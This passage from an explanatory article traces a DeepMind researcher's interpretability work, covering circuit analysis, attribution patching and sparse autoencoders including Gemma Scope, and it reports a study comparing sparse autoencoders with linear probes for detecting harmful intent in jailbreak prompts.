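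The queries and keys for the new labels still pointed in roughly the same directions as before, but they were shorter. So the heads probably combine general information, like "second item", with information specific to the letter B. The team partly ruled out that the heads simply use the position in the text, since patching worked between prompts of different lengths.

Lieberum and colleagues also tried to describe a "correct letter" head as a short program. The program gets the number of each item, finds the one that matches the correct answer, and returns its letter. This is a fair summary for ordinary questions, but a full explanation should also let a reader predict what the head would do with the labels 1, 2, C and D, and the program does not.

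### The answer to the title question

The paper's answer is a qualified yes. The existing methods gave promising results on a very large model, but these were "relatively noisy and at times contradictory". Finding the important components worked considerably better than understanding what they represent. The study covers only the end of one circuit, on a narrow set of questions, and does not test what the same heads do in ordinary text.

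When Nanda shared the paper on LessWrong, he wrote that nothing fundamental had broken at this scale, although the infrastructure was painful and the analysis took many months of manual work. He guessed that circuits are messy in models of every size, and became slightly more optimistic about studying small models, where experiments are much faster. The Chinchilla study cannot show whether the model's size made its circuit messy, because the smaller versions could not do the task and so had no circuit to compare.

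In the comments, a reader asked whether the circuit would become cleaner with more training. Lieberum had suspected during the project that some single letter heads were "proto-correct-letter-heads", early forms of the more general kind. The team never investigated this, and Lieberum thought either outcome was possible. The grokking work gave some reason to expect a network to refine its representations late in training. But if the second option is always labelled B, training does not push the network to distinguish "look for B" from "look for the second option", so the labels might also have to vary. Even with unlimited data, Lieberum expected a model of limited size to spread its features over several components, though people might still be able to interpret them.

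### AtP\*: a cheaper way to search

Unlike logit attribution, activation patching needs a separate run of the model, or forward pass, for each component. That is manageable for 45 components, but testing every neuron in Chinchilla at every position in a 1,024-token text would take 2.7 billion runs.

In *AtP\** (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues studied attribution patching (AtP), a shortcut Nanda had described in 2022. Kramár led the research, Lieberum was the other core contributor, and both were involved in most parts of the project. Shah and Nanda advised.

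The shortcut uses gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an activation changes slightly, and a backward pass, the same procedure that networks use in training, computes the gradients for all activations at once. The estimated effect of replacing an activation $n$ is then

$$\hat{I}(n) = (n_{\text{noise}} - n_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

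where $n_{\text{clean}}$ is its value on the original prompt, $n_{\text{noise}}$ is its value on the other prompt, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the behaviour of interest. If an activation goes from 2 to 5 and the gradient is 0.1, the estimate is 0.3. Two forward passes and one backward pass give such an estimate for every component. Researchers can then patch the highest-ranked components properly, which exposes any that only looked important. Important components with low estimates are a bigger problem, because nobody would check them. The team found two common causes.

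The first is saturated attention. Suppose a head gives one token 99.97% of its attention. A small change to that token's key makes almost no difference, so the gradient is nearly zero. But replacing the key completely might reduce the attention to 12%. The gradient predicts a drop of about 0.3 percentage points, while the real drop is 88 points. To fix this, the team recomputes the attention exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two forward passes.

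The second cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate falls to 0.1. The team's solution, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the estimates. When it blocks the layer responsible for the −9, the estimate rises to 10. In a model with 12 layers, this raises the average to about 1, which happens to match the true effect.

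AtP\* is attribution patching with both corrections. To see how much compute it saves, suppose that someone wants to find the 1,000 most important neurons in Chinchilla for one pair of prompts, and that a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes. The attention correction is not needed for neurons.

| Step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Patching every neuron at every position | 2,700,000,000 |
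| Basic gradient estimate | 4 |
| GradDrop, with 80 layers | 160 |
| Patching the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons | 1,000 |

At a tenth of a second per pass, patching everything would take more than eight years, while the other three steps would take about two minutes in total. These 1,000 neurons are the right ones only if the ranking is good, so the team had to test it against real patching.

The paper tested the methods on Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one pair of prompts, the model has to name the country that Barcelona or Beijing is in. In another, it has to work out who received a drink in a bar. The team counted how many forward passes each method needed to find and check the most important components. Plain AtP clearly beat all the alternatives, which included patching components in random order or in groups. AtP\* improved on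 AtP by finding important components that AtP had ranked far too low. Kramár and colleagues show the gain as curves and give no overall factor.

The corrections are not always worth the extra compute. Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt, so it matters less over many prompts, and the paper recommends leaving out GradDrop in that case. For neurons, that means using plain AtP.

Any ranking could miss a component, so the team also developed a check. Researchers patch random groups of the remaining components and use the results to calculate, at a chosen confidence level, how large a missed effect could be.

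AtP\* did notably worse in one test, where the team ran the model on the other prompt and inserted activations from the original one. The team had no satisfactory explanation for this. The Chinchilla study used the same direction of patching, so it is unclear how well AtP\* would have worked there. The team also did not check whether AtP\* finds the same components as earlier manual research.

An outside programmer has since published an open implementation, koayon, in *AtP\**.

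### Circuit analysis since then

Lieberum and colleagues had asked interpretability researchers to agree on standard methods for these experiments. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, still found no consensus on what should replace an activation. Some researchers add noise, while others use zeros or averages. Li and Janson proposed using the constant value that harms the model's predictions least.

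Individual neurons also turned out to be a poor unit for circuits. Dunefsky and Chlenski, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), point out that an interpretable feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, so a detailed circuit can become too large to handle. They replace an MLP with a transcoder, a wider network that imitates the MLP's output with only a few neurons active at a time. They aim to describe connections that hold for any input, which the explanation of the correct letter heads did not achieve. DeepMind's team turned to sparse autoencoders, another method for studying features instead of individual neurons.

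Nanda has become less hopeful about complete explanations. His profile at MATS, a research training programme, dates this change to mid-2024 (MATS's *Neel Nanda*). In December 2025, he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) that his DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to methods that it can test on current models and connect to a specific safety goal. One of his examples was research at Anthropic on whether a Claude model notices that it is being tested, in which adding a direction to the model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

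## Sparse autoencoders, Gemma Scope and the present role, 2024 to 2026

In 2022, Lieberum doubted that anyone could build an "expanded" view of a network, with one neuron for each feature. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to do roughly that, and most of Lieberum's published work since 2024 has been about them. Lieberum had already asked questions in December 2022 about the toy data in one of the first reports on the method. Researchers choose the true features in toy data, so they can check whether an SAE finds them. They can't check this in a real language model because its true features are unknown.

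### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a language model. It takes an activation vector $x$ with $n$ numbers and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of $M$ directions, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The encoder and the decoder are

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

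The encoder produces $f(x)$, a list of $M$ numbers that are nearly all zero. In early SAEs, $\sigma$ was the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one direction in the dictionary, and the decoder multiplies each column by its number in $f(x)$ and adds the results. For a sentence from a French contract, the SAE might represent the activation as 4 times a direction for French plus 2 times a direction for legal language. Lieberum's later papers call the dictionary entries latents, because an entry may not match a feature that the model uses.

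Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the original activation. The second penalizes using many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. A larger $\lambda$ leads to fewer active latents, which makes the description easier to read but the reconstruction less accurate. In its first two SAE papers, the team looked for training methods that give a more accurate reconstruction with the same number of active latents.

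### Gated SAEs

The natural penalty is the number of active latents, called L0. But this number changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and early SAEs used the sum of the latents' values (L1) instead. The L1 penalty causes a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose the activation is the single number 1 and $\lambda$ is 1. A perfect reconstruction has no error but a penalty of 1. If the SAE outputs 1/2 instead, the squared error is 1/4 and the penalty is 1/2, for a total of 3/4, which is the lowest possible loss. Training therefore pushes the SAE to output half the true value in this example.

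Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, split the encoder into two parts. The gate determines which latents are active, and the other part estimates how strong they are. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer reduces the estimated strengths. The gate's on-off step has no gradient, so the team added a third term to the loss, which is lower when the gate's values before that step also give a good reconstruction.

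The team tested Gated SAEs on three language models with up to 7 billion parameters. In many places in these models, Gated SAEs needed only half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for the same accuracy. Gated SAEs take up to 50% more compute to train, so the team gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. Correcting the strengths in an ordinary SAE produced only a small part of the improvement, which suggests that Gated SAEs also learn better directions.

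Rajamanoharan developed the method after discussions with Lewis Smith. Conmy and Rajamanoharan ran the main experiments and led the writing. Lieberum helped Vikrant Varma write the training code and implemented Kramár's design for a study of whether people could interpret the latents. Raters judged 342 latents without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. On a scale from 0 to 2, Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The team concluded only that Gated latents were at least comparable in interpretability.

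### JumpReLU SAEs

Three months later, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, returned to a single encoder and gave each latent a threshold $\theta$:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, suppose the encoder computes 0.2, 0.4 and 1.3 for one latent on three inputs, and only the third input contains the feature. ReLU keeps all three values, including the two false positives. Subtracting 0.5 before applying ReLU removes them, but also reduces 1.3 to 0.8. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 gives 0, 0 and 1.3.

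A Gated SAE whose two parts share their weights does the same calculation. What changed was the training, which now penalises L0 directly. For any one input, raising the threshold slightly almost never changes anything. The average loss over many inputs does change smoothly, though, because a few values always lie just above the threshold. Its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \left(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\right) p_i(\theta_i)$$

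where $\pi_i$ is the value the encoder computes for latent $i$ before applying the threshold, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is how densely these values lie at the threshold. $I_i$ measures how much worse the reconstruction gets when the latent switches off there, and $\lambda$ is the penalty this saves. If switching off costs more than it saves, training lowers the threshold, and otherwise it raises it. In practice, the team estimates the derivative from values in a narrow window around the threshold.

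On Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, JumpReLU SAEs were consistently more accurate than Gated SAEs with the same number of active latents. They were as good as or slightly better than TopK SAEs, OpenAI's method, which keeps only the $K$ largest values. The paper calls JumpReLU a "mild improvement". JumpReLU SAEs are also more efficient to train than the other two. Some of their latents are active on more than 10% of tokens and tend to be hard to interpret, but there were fewer than 80 of these in a dictionary of 131,000.

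Rajamanoharan had the idea, trained the SAEs and led the writing. Lieberum was "instrumental" in making the training code work for a model of this size, ran the evaluations and wrote the sections on interpretability. Five people rated 405 latents and found the three kinds of SAE about equally interpretable. Lieberum and Nicolas Sonnerat also built an automatic version of this test. Google's Gemini Flash model wrote an explanation of a latent from example texts, then used it to predict how strongly the latent responds to each token. JumpReLU latents did slightly better than Gated ones. But the model made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the explanations, so the test does not show whether they hold for new text.

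### Gemma Scope

Researchers outside the large companies could not easily use SAEs on modern models because a full set was too expensive to train. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained a full set for Google's Gemma 2 models and released it for anyone to use. The paper is the main work on open tools by Lieberum, who is its first author.

| Gemma 2 model | Layers covered | Main dictionary sizes |
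|---|---|---|
| 2B | all 26 | 16,000 and 65,000 |
| 9B | all 42 | 16,000 and 131,000 |
| 27B | 3 of 46 | 131,000 |

In the two smaller models, the team trained SAEs at three places in every layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after both. With two dictionary sizes, that makes 408 SAEs. The team also trained a few more with up to a million latents, and several versions of each SAE with different numbers of active latents, for a total of over 2,000. Counting only one version of each, the SAEs have more than 30 million latents, though many probably overlap.

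The team trained each SAE on between 4 and 16 billion tokens of text. The project used over 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20 million gigabytes) of activations to disk. This was still much cheaper than running the language model again for each new SAE. Getting data to the processors fast enough was also difficult, since a single SAE on the 9B model had to read more than a gigabyte per second. The team therefore set up shared servers so that several training jobs could use the same data after one read. At the speed the paper reports, training one SAE with 131,000 latents on 8 billion tokens takes about a day on eight of Google's TPU chips.

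According to the contribution statement, Lieberum led the work to speed up training and data loading, with significant help from Varma and Smith, and also led the evaluations and the writing. Rajamanoharan led the training of the SAEs, and Conmy led the release of the code and weights. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) called Gemma Scope a collective effort and named Lieberum first.

For the main evaluation, the team replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted text. SAEs on the residual stream worsened predictions the most, probably because everything later in the model depends on it. Those on a single attention or MLP output had a smaller effect, even when their reconstructions were about as inaccurate. The SAEs worked best on mathematics problems and worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament texts,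 perhaps because their training text was mostly English. SAEs trained on the base model worked almost as well on the chat version as SAEs trained on the chat version itself.

Larger dictionaries gave better reconstructions for the same number of active latents. But a larger SAE may split one latent into several more specialised ones instead of finding new features, and Lieberum and colleagues did not know whether this makes the SAE more or less useful. They also noted that there was no agreed way to measure an SAE's quality. The paper ends with a list of open problems written by Nanda, including whether SAEs find the model's true concepts.

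Outside researchers have used this work. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), for example, breaks MLP activations into features with JumpReLU SAEs, for which it cites the Gemma Scope paper, and argues that these features are a better unit of analysis than neurons.

### Detecting harmful intent

By March 2025, the team was less optimistic about SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and six colleagues, including Lieberum, published a long LessWrong post on whether SAEs help with a practical task, and the main results were negative. Smith, Rajamanoharan and Conmy signed the section on the main experiment.

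The task was to recognise when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the request contains a jailbreak, text meant to get around the model's safety training. The team also included prompts that only look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. They used 4,046 examples for training and another 3,850, with different sources and jailbreaks, to test whether the methods generalise.

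The simple alternative was a linear probe, which classifies a prompt by a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector, with weights learned from labelled examples. The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on new kinds of prompts, because a classifier that can use only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

Instead, the linear probe generalized better. It scored 1.0 on the training data, 1.0 on similar prompts and 0.999 on the new kind, where the score is the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The best single latent was much worse, even on the training data. Classifiers with about 20 latents could fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but were clearly worse on the new kind. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of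 the gap.

In another experiment, the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. This reduced performance by 0.002 on similar prompts and by 0.048 on the new kind. So the reconstruction lacked information that the probe needed to generalise.

SAEs did help the team find mistakes in its data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences before the main comparison. Removing them probably helped the linear probe too.

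Smith and colleagues wrote that these results alone would not have changed the team's direction. But other groups had found that SAEs did not beat simpler methods for removing knowledge from a model or steering its behaviour, and most of the successes were on narrow or artificial tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, compared probes on many datasets and also found that SAEs rarely helped. The team argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat other methods. It made improving SAEs a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them, but kept them as a tool, especially for investigating unexplained behaviour.

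### The case for SAEs

Sam Marks, who had used SAEs to remove a gender bias from a classifier, thought the experiment did not test the main claims about SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not make a classifier with few latents generalise better, because that depends on whether harmful intent is a simple combination of the model's concepts. He saw the result as evidence about the limits of interpretability in general. His objection to the comparison between latents and probes is a good one, but it does not explain why probes also got worse on the SAE's reconstruction.

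One of the post's authors replied to Marks that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, and that detecting harmful intent is one. If linear probes succeed and SAEs fail, that counts against SAEs, whether the model has no concept of harmful intent or the SAEs are bad at finding it. The same author said that the team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved, so we can't infer Lieberum's own view from the post.

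Marks considers interpretability most valuable when nobody can collect data that isolates the unwanted behaviour. For example, once researchers know about the gender bias, they can find the latents responsible and switch them off, without any examples that break the correlation between gender and occupation. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words had also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

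Another commenter pointed out that a linear probe learns the concept from labels, while an SAE has to find the model's own concepts without them. If the model's representation of harm differs slightly from the benchmark's definition, an SAE could describe the model correctly and still score worse than the probe. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs can predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request.

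*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, added to the doubts by again testing SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of the four kinds of SAE found only 7–9% of the true features, although their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. Real activations may differ, but this is a problem for evaluations like those in Gemma Scope, which mostly measure reconstruction quality.

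It is also unclear how much researchers need SAEs. Marks wrote that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, had turned out to work well in an experiment where SAEs had first seemed the best method. Marks saw this as a reason to think that interpretability as a whole matters less than researchers had believed.

### Gemma Scope 2 and the present role

The team released a second set of SAEs, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 19 December 2025. The company hopes researchers will use them to debug unexpected behaviour and audit AI agents. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The transcoders make it easier to trace how one latent affects another. The two smallest models also have versions that work across all layers at once, so that researchers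 can follow a computation through the whole model.

Some changes address weaknesses of the earlier work. The SAEs for the chat models now learn from those models' own replies, whereas the first release used ordinary text in a chat format. A new penalty on overactive latents removed every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. The paper recommends using SAEs to study circuits and strange model behaviour, but says the team is "less excited" about research into new kinds of SAE.

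Callum McDougall led this project and did most of the work. Lieberum is the fourth of six authors and is credited in the paper only with designing the original training code, mainly with Varma. McDougall and the others then adapted that code.

Earlier that month, Nanda had explained the team's turn to pragmatic interpretability. Another post from the team shows that this approach can lead to work far removed from SAEs. To find out which stage of training gives Gemini its safety-related behaviour, the researchers took a version that had only learned to predict text and trained it on Gemini's example conversations. They were surprised that most of the behaviour seemed to come from these two stages rather than from the reinforcement learning that normally follows. Neither post shows what Lieberum thinks of the change or what he has worked on since.

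As of December 2025, Lieberum was still at Google. The Gemma Scope 2 paper lists Google as the affiliation of all its authors but does not give their job titles or teams.
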